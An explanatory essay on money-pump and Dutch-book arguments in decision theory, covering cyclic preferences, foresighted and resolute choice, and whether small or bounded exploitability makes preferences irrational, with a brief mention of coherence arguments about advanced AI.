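# Money-pump arguments against agents whose exploitability is small or bounded

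## Preferences, money pumps and the size of a loss

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept one by one, and that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. The agent can be anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a committee or a computer program. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that rational preferences have to fit together in certain ways, because an agent whose preferences don't could be led to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gave the first example, a story about a job offer, and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. The name "money pump" came ten years later.

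The victim in that story pays $25 a trade, which in 1955 was an annoying loss but not a disastrous one, and the story ends before we learn how long he keeps paying. A money pump has the same logical form whether it takes one cent or a house. Rational choice theorists disagree about whether the size of the loss matters, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions.

### Preferences, and how they fail to fit together

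A preference here is an agent's comparison of how valuable two options are to that agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines strict preference and indifference using one relation, ranking one option at least as high as another. You strictly prefer A to B if you rank A at least as high as B and don't rank B at least as high as A. You are indifferent if you rank each at least as high as the other.

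In the remaining case, you rank neither option at least as high as the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a short book that defends the whole family of these arguments, calls this a preferential gap. A gap is easy to confuse with indifference, but you can tell them apart by improving one option slightly. If you are indifferent between two $10 notes, an extra penny on either will decide the matter. But if you were choosing between caring for your mother and fighting for your country, as in Sartre's case, and the army added a free pair of socks, you would probably be as stuck as before. You have a gap only if you have compared the options and still rank neither at least as high as the other.

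The socks are a sweetening of the army option. In Gustafsson's terms, a sweetening of an option is certainly better in one respect you care about and otherwise the same, and a souring is certainly worse in one respect and otherwise the same. Money pumps rely mostly on sourings, because ending up with the same option after paying for it is a souring.

Three properties of preferences come up often. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, you either prefer one or are indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever you rank X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, you also rank X at least as high as Z. They are acyclic if no chain of strict preferences leads back to where it started. Transitive preferences are always acyclic, but acyclic preferences can be intransitive. Gustafsson's book gives the example of a coffee drinker who likes her coffee sweet and can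 taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but strictly prefers three to one. These preferences are intransitive but acyclic. Now suppose she also wants to cut down on sugar whenever she can't taste the difference. Then her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

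Groups can easily have cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of a committee ranks three options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the members then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the committee votes on the options in pairs, its preferences form a cycle even though each member's preferences are orderly.

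Expected utility theory adds a rule for risky options. Your preferences fit the theory, and are called coherent, if every outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that you always prefer the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, preferences fit if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence (mixing the same chance of some third thing into two options doesn't change which you prefer) and continuity (if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then you prefer a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefer Y when it is low enough).

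### One round with the dean

In the 1955 story, a cynical department head offers a Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B because the grander title is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in title. None of these judgments is silly on its own.

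Gustafsson retells the story with a dean who charges $20 a swap. Mr. S. starts with contract A. The dean says he would surely prefer C, and Mr. S. pays $20 to switch. The dean then points out that B is more prestigious than C for only slightly less money, and Mr. S. pays another $20. Finally, the dean offers A, which is more prestigious than B for only slightly less money, and collects a third $20. Mr. S. now has the contract he started with and has lost $60, and the dean is already suggesting C again.

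Gustafsson argues that if you strictly prefer one thing to another, you must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some amount, perhaps a tiny one, that you would give up to get it. On this view, if Mr. S. prefers C to A, he should be willing to pay something to swap A for C. The margin of a swap is the most you would pay for it, and the pump works only if $20 is within Mr. S.'s margin for all three swaps. An agent who cares only about whole cents, and won't pay one, can still be exploited, because the exploiter can offer a swap with a small chance of costing a cent. The exploiter could also ask for something other than money, as long as the agent wants more of it.

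Mr. S. could have kept A by refusing every offer, but he followed a plan that left him with A minus $60, which he likes strictly less. His plan was dominated, meaning that he could have followed another plan whose result he prefers. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that writers often treat "dominated strategy", "exploitation" and "money-pumping" as rough synonyms, but their meanings differ slightly. Suppose Mr. S. pays $20 for C when he could have had C for free by choosing differently at the start. He has followed a dominated plan, but he prefers what he now has to the A he started with. The dean also had to give up a contract to get the $20, whereas the exploiter in a money pump gives up nothing.

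An agent's exploitability is the sure loss, compared with walking away, that an exploiter can cause without knowing more than the agent does. The condition about knowledge matters because someone with inside information can swindle anyone, so losing to them is no sign that the agent's preferences are at fault. Gustafsson therefore requires that the victim know the whole series of offers in advance, which the original Mr. S. did not.

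Whether he would have paid anyway depends on how he chooses. A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the only one. A foresighted chooser reasons backward from the last offer to predict his later choices, and takes them into account when choosing now. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it, even if he would prefer to break it at some later offer.

If Mr. S. is myopic, his preferences require him to accept every one of the dean's offers, which makes the pump forcing. In a non-forcing pump, at least one step is merely permitted. Suppose you have an apple and a preferential gap between apples and oranges. A trader offers you an orange for the apple, and you may accept. He then offers you a slightly bruised apple for the orange. If you also have a preferential gap between the orange and the bruised apple, you may accept again, and you end up with a worse apple than you started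 with. But you were free to stop after the first swap, in which case the trader would only have exchanged an orange for an apple. Pumps that exploit intransitive indifference are also non-forcing. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste may swap three lumps of sugar for two and two for one as even trades, then pay to get back to three, but her preferences don't require her to make the even trades.

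### What the loss depends on

In a simple pump like the dean's, the total loss depends on the margin for each swap, the number of rounds before the agent stops or its preferences shift, and the stakes.

The margin by which an agent prefers one option to another limits what it will pay to swap. If Mr. S. would pay up to $20 for one swap, $5 for the next and a cent for the last, the dean can get at most $25.01 out of a round. The dean may well get less, since a pump doesn't need a payment at every step. In the bare version Gustafsson starts from, the first two swaps are free and only the last one costs anything. A cycle is slight in the most natural sense when the agent does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but would pay next to nothing for any of the swaps.

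The loss can grow without limit over repeated rounds, but repetition also requires the most extra assumptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a stamp collector pays 10 cents a swap, so she has paid 30 cents after one round and 60 after two. The dealer can keep going forever only if, however much she has already paid, the next swap is still worth some further payment to her. Real people would soon violate that assumption. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* reports the philosopher Frederic Schick's reply that Mr. S. might simply "get the drift" and stop dealing. The payments might also change what Mr. S. wants. His preferences form a cycle because $500 a year matters less to him than a step up in title. Once he has given the dean $2,000, $500 may well matter more. He would then prefer B to A, C to B and C to A, which is not a cycle. Davidson and colleagues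 allowed for something close to this when they wrote that they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he turned out to have changed his mind about A and C along the way.

A money pump can run forever and still take only a limited amount. The assumption requires only that some payment is always acceptable, and the payments can shrink. If Mr. S. pays $60 in the first round, $30 in the second, $15 in the third and so on, his total loss never reaches $120.

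The size of the loss also depends on the stakes. A margin of $20 on a $5,000 salary is 0.4 per cent, and 0.4 per cent of a $2.50 stamp is one cent. An agent can be equally inconsistent about both, in the sense that it would give up the same share of the value to complete the same cycle of trades, but it would lose two thousand times as much on the salary.

Two agents with the same preference cycle can therefore lose very different amounts, and checking only whether their preferences are cyclic misses this difference. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, each by about a cent. A dealer gives her the first two swaps for free and charges a cent for the third. She then notices the pattern and stops trading, having lost one cent. Mr. S. has the same cycle over his three contracts, but he pays $60 a round, never catches on and never changes his mind. After ten rounds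 he has lost $600, and after the eighty-fourth he has lost more than a year's pay as a professor.

There are four main views about this, some of them compatible. Gustafsson holds that any exploitable inconsistency is a fault whatever the amount lost, so the collector's one cent is as much a sign of irrationality as Mr. S.'s thousands. Others think an agent can avoid the loss by the way it chooses. For instance, Mr. S. could resolve in advance, as the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed, to refuse any trade that would end with the dean taking his money. A third view, common among economists who study shoppers, treats the loss as a matter of degree and tries to measure it. One such measure, the money pump index, is the money someone could extract from a consumer's inconsistent purchases as a share of the spending involved. Finally, some people who write about advanced AI, including Grace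 (2021) in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, think that small losses still push an agent towards coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes this push as a "non-zero pressure" that doesn't imply the agent must be coherent.

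## Whether planning ahead protects an agent with cyclic preferences

Mr. S. lost $60 a round because he was myopic and took each offer as it came. In 1986 Frederic Schick objected that someone who sees where the trades are leading will refuse them, and "need not act as if he wore blinders".

The objection gets much of its force from a rule that defenders of money pumps themselves accept, that a victim's loss counts as evidence only if he knows every offer in advance. If Mr. S. knows them all, he can foresee that the series would leave him with his old contract and less money, and so he can avoid the loss. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz calls this the modern view. He had held it himself in 1995, as had Edward McClennen in 1990.

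### The three-step pump, worked backward

Checking Schick's objection means following the foresighted chooser's reasoning from the last offer back to the first, a method usually called backward induction.

Suppose the dean offers Mr. S. C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B, and charges $20 for the last swap only. Let A− mean having contract A and $20 less. Mr. S. prefers A to B by more than $20, so he prefers A− to B. He prefers C to A, and so presumably to A− as well. He knows all three offers in advance, and the dean makes no further offers once Mr. S. refuses one.

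If Mr. S. held B at the last offer, he would pay to swap it for A−. So if he holds C and the dean offers B, accepting would eventually leave him with A−. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse. He would therefore keep C if he took it at the start. Since he prefers C to A, he accepts C, refuses B, and pays nothing.

Rabinowicz shows that a pump in which every swap costs money fails against a foresighted agent, whatever the length of the cycle or the number of rounds. Such an agent correctly predicts where the trading will end, so he makes the first trade only if he prefers that outcome to what he already has. He may pay for a swap or two, but he ends up with something he prefers.

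A plan alone would not protect Mr. S. Gustafsson describes a naive chooser, who picks an outcome he likes from all those he could reach and heads for it without asking whether he will still want to stop there. A naive Mr. S. may well choose B, even though he prefers another outcome to it, since the same is true of A and C. He makes the first two swaps as planned. Then the dean offers him A for $20 (A−), and he pays because he prefers that to B. The foresighted Mr. S. avoids this because he predicts that he would choose A− over B, and so stops swapping before he reaches that offer.

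### A dean who keeps coming back

Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that Schick's objection relies on Mr. S. keeping what he has and getting no further offers once he refuses. In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump without this feature. The dean makes exactly three offers, moving on to the next swap in the cycle if Mr. S. accepts and repeating the same offer if he refuses.

This table gives Mr. S.'s best move for each contract he might hold, and the contract he would end up with.

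| Contract in hand | One offer left | Two offers left | Three offers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | takes C, ends with C | takes C, ends with B | takes C, ends with A− |
| C | takes B, ends with B | takes B, ends with A− | |
| B | pays for A, ends with A− | | |

With one offer left, he takes whichever option he prefers. Suppose he holds C with two offers left. If he accepts B, he will have one offer left and end up with A−. If he refuses, he will still hold C with one offer left and end up with B. He prefers A− to B, so he accepts. If he holds A with two offers left, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so he accepts again. At the start, then, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so he accepts. After three trades, he holds the contract he started with and has paid $20.

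Refusing doesn't help Mr. S. because it no longer stops the offers. It only uses one up, so he finishes one step further back in the cycle, with a contract he likes less than the one he would otherwise have reached. Rabinowicz proves that the same holds for any number of options and rounds, provided the agent would still pay for the next swap however much he has already paid.

The proof has a weakness that later led Rabinowicz to look for a better pump. To find out where refusing the first offer would lead, Mr. S. has to predict what he would do next. But if backward induction is right, refusing is a mistake, and it is unclear why he should trust himself not to make another. The game theorist Ken Binmore raised this worry about backward induction in general in 1987.

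Gustafsson shows that an agent with cyclic preferences who plans ahead can avoid the pump if he expects to choose badly after a mistake. Suppose Mr. S. thinks that accepting the first offer would be a mistake, and that after making it he would stop choosing sensibly and keep C whatever the dean offered. Suppose he also thinks that if he refuses the first offer he will go on choosing sensibly, which means taking C and then B. Accepting would then leave him with C, and refusing would leave him with B, which he prefers, so accepting is a mistake, as he supposed. The case is a bit odd but consistent, and the dean makes no money from it.

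Rabinowicz had thought that such a short pump was safe, because an agent who starts out confident in his own judgment can explain away a slip or two as isolated. Dougherty replies that this reasoning applies only to agents who start out confident. Others may lose faith in themselves after one mistake, and even a fairly confident agent who has made two in a row may suspect that they are not a coincidence.

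Dougherty's own pump avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on predictions. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her a strawberry for a vanilla plus a small payment, then a chocolate for a strawberry, then a vanilla for a chocolate. If she accepts all three offers, she will again have one pint of each but less money, and she can foresee this. But whatever she does about the other two offers, accepting any one of them replaces a flavour with one she likes better. For instance, if she refused only the first, she would end up with two vanillas, a chocolate and all her money, and she would rather have paid to swap one of those vanillas for a strawberry.

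This pump works on fewer agents than Rabinowicz's. Jones's tastes must not depend on how many pints she already has, and the options must be things she can own several of, which rules out Mr. S.'s three jobs. Her choices must also not influence one another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, doubt that anyone can guarantee this, since a choice now could make her less rational later.

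### Paying the dean to go away

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's own solution reverses the three-step pump. Mr. S. holds A and again knows the whole series in advance, but this time the dean stops when Mr. S. accepts an offer and continues when he refuses. The dean first offers to let Mr. S. keep A for $20. If Mr. S. refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B for free. If he refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for C, also for free.

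If the dean got as far as offering C, Mr. S. would take it, because he prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B when the dean offered it. This means that refusing to pay the $20 would leave him with B. He prefers A− (A less $20) to B, so he pays the $20 to keep A, the contract he already has.

The Upfront Money Pump, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call it, works only on people who think ahead. A myopic Mr. S. would refuse to pay $20 for nothing, refuse B because he prefers A, accept C because he prefers it to A, and keep all his money.

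It also requires less trust in Mr. S.'s later choices than the pump with repeated offers. Each move that backward induction recommends here ends the dealings, which makes the decision problem "BI-terminating" (BI stands for backward induction). So the argument never depends on what Mr. S. would do after a mistake. Suppose that refusing to pay the $20 were rational. Mr. S. would then reach the offer of B without having made a mistake, and he could still trust himself. If refusing B were also rational, he would reach the offer of C without a mistake and take it. But he would foresee this when the dean offered B, and he would take B because he prefers it to C. So refusing B can't be rational. He would also foresee taking B when the dean asked for the $20, and he would pay because he prefers A− to B. So refusing to pay isn't rational either, which contradicts the supposition.

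The same proof doesn't work for the repeated offers. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. Mr. S. would then end up with B. To get a contradiction, we would have to show that accepting would have led him to A−, which he prefers. But if refusing is rational, accepting may be a mistake, and we can't say what he would do after making it. As late as 2014, Rabinowicz thought that any pump against a foresighted agent with cyclic preferences would have this weakness.

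The Upfront pump also works on longer cycles. The exploiter first lets the agent pay to keep what it has, then offers the other options in the order of the cycle. If the agent would always pay one more cent for the next swap, a long enough series of offers can raise the price past a million dollars.

One might defend Mr. S.'s decision to pay on the grounds that he can't get A for free, because he can't stop himself from taking B later. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given what Mr. S. prefers, but he objects to the preferences, which are the only reason Mr. S. can't rely on himself to keep A. If those preferences over the contracts were complete and transitive, refusing to pay would never leave Mr. S. with anything he liked less than A, so he would have no reason to pay the dean.

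### Refusing anything that might end badly

A foresighted agent could still refuse to trade. Suppose Mr. S. follows a rule of never taking a step, if he can avoid it, that might lead to an outcome he wouldn't have chosen from the full set of options. Gustafsson calls this self-regulation, and the philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended it.

It isn't obvious what Mr. S. would pick from the full menu, because for each of A, B, C and A−, he prefers another option. Gustafsson uses a more forgiving test, which rules out an option only if Mr. S. prefers some other option both to it and to everything he likes less than it. This rules out A−, because he prefers A both to A− and to B, the only option he likes less than A−. It leaves the three contracts at full value. Since paying the $20 leads to A−, a self-regulating Mr. S. refuses to pay in the Upfront pump, ends up with one of those contracts, and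 keeps his $20.

Gustafsson replies that the proof above still applies to Mr. S., who will end up with B if he refuses to pay and then goes on choosing rationally. He likes B less than A−, so he saves the $20 by acting against his own preferences. Ahmed answers that Mr. S. still saves the money. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, since his own question is whether cyclic preferences are rational. But if the question is how much Mr. S. stands to lose, Ahmed's answer is good, at least for this pump.

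Gustafsson has another pump, using a lottery, that does get the money. Suppose Mr. S. has no contract yet, only a ticket that gives him an equal chance of A, B or C. The dean offers to leave him alone for $20, payable now. If Mr. S. says no, the dean will wait until he has drawn a contract and then offer him the one he prefers to it for $40, which is C if he draws A, A if he draws B, and B if he draws C. Assume that each of these swaps is worth more than $40 to him. He knows he would accept, so saying no gives him an equal chance of the three contracts, less $40. Saying yes gives him the same chances, less $20, so he pays the $20.

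Self-regulation doesn't protect the agent, because the rule only covers results that he can avoid. He wouldn't have picked either of these two results from the full menu, which includes the ticket for free, but he can't avoid both.

### Keeping to a plan

A foresighted agent predicts his own later choices much as he would predict somebody else's. McClennen argued in his 1990 book that this leaves the agent exploitable in various ways, and that an agent who can make a plan and keep to it does better. Such a resolute agent considers all the outcomes he could reach, picks one worth choosing, and follows the path to it. A resolute Mr. S. who faces the Upfront pump decides to refuse every offer, does so, and keeps both A and his $20.

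Rabinowicz notes that the agent needs an option worth choosing before it can plan. Some people with cyclic preferences can easily choose from the full set of options, but others may find every option in the cycle unacceptable because they prefer another to it, and so would have no plan to follow. McClennen dealt with this by assuming that a rational way of evaluating options always leaves the agent at least one acceptable option.

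Resolute choice is also relevant to the common complaint that money pumps seem to assume agents with no memory. If Mr. S. remembers that he had A for free an hour ago, the complaint goes, surely he can refuse to pay for it now. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* lists, among the assumptions of a money pump, that the agent's past trades don't influence what he now prefers. The foresighted Mr. S. knows the whole series of offers, including the ones he has already dealt with, but he doesn't let those affect his choice. Gustafsson makes this an explicit principle, Decision-Tree Separability, on which the rationality of an option at a given choice doesn't depend on any part of the decision problem that the agent can no longer reach.

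Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, works out what an agent could do without that principle. He treats the agent at successive moments as a series of selves who can cooperate, each of whom promises never to take a step that belongs only to dominated plans. This stops a money pump, because an agent who refuses to pay the fee keeps it and has all the same opportunities. It doesn't rule out every dominated plan, as Jaffray shows with an example. He also asks why the later selves should cooperate.

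Jaffray's method was meant for agents who dislike unknown probabilities. It doesn't transfer directly to Mr. S. because every plan open to him is dominated. Whatever he ends up with, he could have had something he prefers. He would need a narrower promise, such as never paying for a contract that he could keep for free.

Gustafsson accepts that a resolute agent wouldn't pay, but doubts that anyone has explained how an agent can be resolute while its cyclic preferences remain both unchanged and rational. Once Mr. S. has refused to pay and refused B, as planned, he holds A and the dean offers him C for free. He prefers C to A, so it is unclear why he would refuse.

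He might refuse against his own preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational if that preference already accounts for everything Mr. S. cares about. A defender could say that the plan has served him well, since without it he would have paid the dean. But by now the $20 is safe whatever he does, and sticking to the plan would only deprive him of a contract he would rather have.

Perhaps Mr. S. stopped preferring C when he adopted the plan, which is roughly how McClennen's book describes it. Then he is safe because his preferences no longer form a cycle, and Gustafsson counts that as a success for the money-pump argument. Or perhaps he made himself unable to accept, but that would be an extra option at the start of the original problem. Gustafsson says that if we add this option, we can also attach a cost to it, and if the cost is high enough, Mr. S. faces his original problem again.

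The most promising idea is that he cares about keeping to his plan, or about not paying for what he could have had for free. Keeping A as planned and taking C after abandoning the plan are then different results from plain A and plain C, and he can consistently prefer the first to the second. Gustafsson answers that it is not reasonable to care about these things for their own sake. By the time the dean offers C, the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and the free A he passed up earlier is a sunk cost. And if agents could distinguish between results however they liked, no series of choices would count as inconsistent.

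McClennen seems to have recognized the difficulty. In 1997 he wrote that the best account would probably combine several of these ideas, and that he hadn't yet worked out one that fully satisfied him.

Gustafsson admits that he is making a substantial claim about what it is rational to want, which goes beyond purely formal decision theory. An example from the economist Mark Machina shows why the claim is contestable. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin comes up for Abigail, and now the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat. She seems to care about what might have happened but no longer can. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different result from Abigail getting it unfairly. But a defender of resolute choice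 can describe Mr. S. and his plan in the same way. Gustafsson has to say that fairness is reasonable to want for its own sake and that keeping one's resolutions isn't, and I suspect many readers will find the second claim less obvious than he does.

Rabinowicz takes a position between the two. He regards resoluteness as an ability that people have to varying degrees and that usually works better over minutes than over years. It is good to have, but rationality doesn't require it. His "wise" chooser considers only the plans he expects to carry out. Mr. S. should therefore plan to refuse all three offers if he knows he can hold out, and pay the $20 if he knows he would give in.

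Rabinowicz also doubts that the loss proves anything about Mr. S.'s rationality. Suppose a wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. If they own everything jointly and each can trade alone, a dealer can sell her y for x, sell him z for y, and sell her x for z, charging a fee each time. Neither of them is irrational, and Rabinowicz thinks that one person at different times can be somewhat like this couple. Brian Hedden drew a similar comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Gustafsson replies that, unlike those players, who want different things, Mr. S. wants exactly the same things at every offer, so one would expect him to be able to cooperate with himself.

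### What the dean has to control

Foresight alone doesn't make cyclic preferences safe. But the argument that they are exploitable depends on Mr. S. keeping the same preferences throughout, trusting his own judgment as long as he hasn't made a mistake, and judging each choice only by what he can still reach. Someone who thinks he is safe can deny any one of these assumptions, but it has to be false of Mr. S. himself. For example, a resolute person would keep the $20, but that doesn't protect Mr. S. unless he is resolute.

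The dean also has to fix the whole series of offers and make Mr. S. believe in it. If Mr. S. suspected that the offer of C in the Upfront pump would never come, he would keep A when the dean offered B. Knowing this, he would refuse to pay at the start. The dean collects his $20 only because Mr. S. is sure that the offer of C would come, although the dean never has to make it if the pump works. With repeated offers, the dean must also keep Mr. S. from leaving. If Mr. S. can end the dealings whenever he likes, he takes C and leaves, as he did in the three-step pump.

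Outsiders can also reduce or prevent the loss. Suppose a colleague is known to give A in exchange for B. Taking B from the dean would then only get Mr. S. his old contract back, so he would hold out for C and pay nothing. Or suppose somebody sells a reliable way to bind oneself to refuse all offers for $5. Mr. S. would buy it and lose $5 instead of $20. If he can bind himself for free, he loses nothing.

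Even when all the required conditions hold, the dean can charge no more than Mr. S. would pay to have A instead of B, both in the Upfront pump and in the one with repeated offers. If that is one cent, the dean gets at most one cent each time he runs the series.

The dean also has to know how Mr. S. makes decisions. A myopic Mr. S. pays in the three-step pump but not in the Upfront one, while a foresighted Mr. S. pays only in the Upfront one. If the dean guesses wrong, he collects nothing and has replaced a $5,000 contract with one that costs him $6,000 a year.

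## The view that any exploitable inconsistency is a fault, however small the loss

In 1974 Burros objected that people with cyclic preferences need lose only negligible amounts to a money pump. Schick rejected this objection, even though he thought foresight could protect people from money pumps. He wrote that paying anything for something you could have kept for free is enough to make the point. Gustafsson agrees, and takes the exploitation itself, whatever the amount, as the sign of irrationality.

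### From one possible situation to all of them

Gustafsson relies here on two principles. Under the Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational to knowingly pay any amount, however small, of anything you care about for what you could have had by walking away. Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, if a combination of preferences would force you to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation.

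Suppose Mr. S. has a twin with the same cyclic preferences who works for an honest dean instead of a corrupt one. The twin never loses his money, but Gustafsson would call him just as irrational as Mr. S., because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on the situation you happen to be in. Gustafsson describes this as there being no rational luck, by analogy with the debate about moral luck, which is about whether we can blame people for things outside their control.

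Preferential Invulnerability makes the probability of facing a money pump irrelevant. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may find it very unlikely that it will ever face one. This would be a serious objection without the principle, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing a cent is negligible, but the principle requires only that the pump be possible. Gustafsson says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to do any harm. His argument therefore isn't threatened by Derek Parfit's point that cyclic preferences can also have good effects, but it also doesn't show how much an agent will lose from a slight inconsistency.

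One could also reject the principle and judge preferences by how well they serve the agent in situations it has some chance of facing. We don't call a raincoat faulty just because it would leak at the bottom of the sea. On this approach, the twin's preferences would serve him badly in the wrong office, but it remains open whether that makes them irrational in his own office.

If one possible situation is enough to show that a set of preferences is faulty, defenders of the principle also have to check that no situation would show everyone's preferences to be faulty. Infinite series of offers seem to do this. Suppose the dean offers Mr. S. one dollar after another without end. Mr. S. can stop whenever he likes and keep what he has collected, but if he never stops, he has to give it all back and pay a fine. Even someone with coherent preferences would seem to want each next dollar, and taking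 all of them leads to the fine.

Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require a foresighted person to accept every offer. If it did, he would foresee that accepting the first one leads to the fine, so he ought to refuse it, which contradicts the supposition. But wherever he stops, he passes up a sure gain. Gustafsson therefore doesn't count passing up a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, and in a case like this one a person can be blameless even if the gain is a fortune. He counts only paying for what you could have kept, which is a fault even if you pay just one cent.

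### Two opinions about the same bet

David Lewis gave a reason for ignoring the size of the loss in a closely related argument about probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by your own odds but together guarantee you a loss. Suppose you give Red and Blue a 40 per cent chance each of winning the league, but when asked for the chance that one of the two will win, you say 79 per cent. You would then pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Red wins and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if Blue wins, and you would sell a ticket that pays $1 if either wins for 79 cents. You lose a cent whatever happens, because if Red or Blue wins you collect a dollar and pay out a dollar, and if neither wins no more money changes hands.

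Lewis (2010), in *Why conditionalize?*, written in 1972 as a course handout, read the argument as showing that you hold contradictory opinions about the value of one and the same transaction, not as a warning about swindlers. There "aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", he noted, and you can refuse to do business with any you see coming. The Red and Blue tickets together pay exactly what the either-team ticket pays, yet you value that payoff at 80 cents in one form and 79 in the other. If the tickets paid a million dollars, the same mistake would cost you $10,000, but your opinions would be no more contradictory.

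Levy notes that similar remarks apply to money pumps, and describes a version that Gustafsson published in 2013 that involves no trades. Mr. S. has to choose one of the three contracts, and whichever he chooses, he prefers another. His preferences have the same fault as before, even though he loses no money.

Levy himself isn't persuaded, because this version assumes that preferences between two options carry over to a choice among three. He borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But Maurice would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then look cowardly. Given all three options, Maurice can happily choose Rome. Gustafsson argues that Maurice cares about cowardice, so staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one are different options,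 and his preferences don't form a cycle. Levy accepts that such redescription can't remove every cycle, but he thinks that even someone with a real cycle might be content with a choice from all the options.

The analogy with Dutch books is also looser than it looks. The two tickets are clearly worth the same as the one, because they pay the same whatever happens. Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but this gives him a second, contrary opinion about A and B only if preferences must be transitive, which is the point in dispute. A defender of the analogy can reply that Mr. S. approves of each of the dean's three swaps and disapproves of the three together, which amount to handing over $20. But that reply makes the argument depend on the trades again. Rabinowicz compares his pump with a Dutch book against people whose present probabilities don't match the ones they expect to have later.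 Both work only if the exploiter is persistent, which adds to his doubt that the loss proves irrationality.

### How a one-cent margin can cost a million dollars

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz present the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump for readers who still think a one-cent loss is too small to worry about. It is a very long version of the pump in which Mr. S. pays to keep A, and the dean again stops as soon as Mr. S. accepts an offer.

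| Offer | If Mr. S. accepts | If he refuses, he will end up with |
|---|---|---|
| First | A for $1,000,000.02 | B for $1,000,000.01 |
| Second | B for $1,000,000.01 | C for $1,000,000.00 |
| Third | C for $1,000,000.00 | A for $999,999.99 |
| … | … | … |
| Third from last | A for $0.03 | B for $0.02 |
| Second from last | B for $0.02 | C for $0.01 |
| Last | C for $0.01 | A for free |

At the last offer, Mr. S. would pay a cent for C, because he prefers it to A. So if he refused the offer before it, he would end up with C for one cent, and he would rather have B for two. The same reasoning applies in every row of the table, where he can have a contract he prefers for one cent more than the one he would otherwise end up with. So he accepts the first offer, and pays over a million dollars for the contract he already holds.

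The series contains 100,000,002 offers, although the dean only has to make one of them. At one offer a second, the rest would take more than three years, and Mr. S. has to believe that the dean would keep making offers for that long.

The pump also works only if, however much the contracts cost him, Mr. S. would still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A whenever the one he prefers costs a cent more. He almost certainly doesn't meet this condition. He would hardly still prefer a step up in rank to an extra $500 a year if he had to find a million dollars. This protects him even before he is poor, because the pump depends on his preferences between outcomes in which he would be poor. If he would drop the cycle at some price, he can foresee that now.

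Suppose Mr. S.'s preferences cycle as long as the price stays under $2,000, and above this he prefers whichever contract leaves him with more money. The dean can then build the series up to $1,999.98 and collect that. Adding more expensive offers won't get the dean more for nothing. At those prices Mr. S. accepts an offer only if he prefers it to what refusing would bring, and because his preferences there are orderly, this can't lead him in a circle. At most the dean can sell him a contract he really does like better.

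The price also levels off if the margin shrinks fast enough as the price rises, just as shrinking payments would cap what Mr. S. loses over repeated rounds. So a tiny inconsistency can be ruinous, but only for an agent whose margins stay the same as the price rises. A computer program that ranked contracts by a fixed table, regardless of how much money it had left, would be more vulnerable than a professor.

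### Whether one flaw spreads to everything

Katja Grace, who thinks that small losses still push agents towards coherence, gives a simpler example. An agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. A trader buys its apple for $1 and sells it back for $2, so the agent loses a dollar a round. The agent can refuse, since it regards each trade as even.

Grace thinks the problem extends well beyond apples. The agent will buy or sell an apple for $1, and will also buy or sell one for $2. Through a series of these trades, all of which it regards as even, it can get from any combination of apples and dollars to any other. So it is implicitly indifferent between four apples and two, and between being a dollar in debt and winning the lottery.

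The inconsistency also affects how the agent values other goods. If the agent thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, the loaf is worth one apple at the apple's higher price and two at the lower one. If the agent can trade everything else it values for money in the same way, it implicitly values everything the same. Grace compares this with logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

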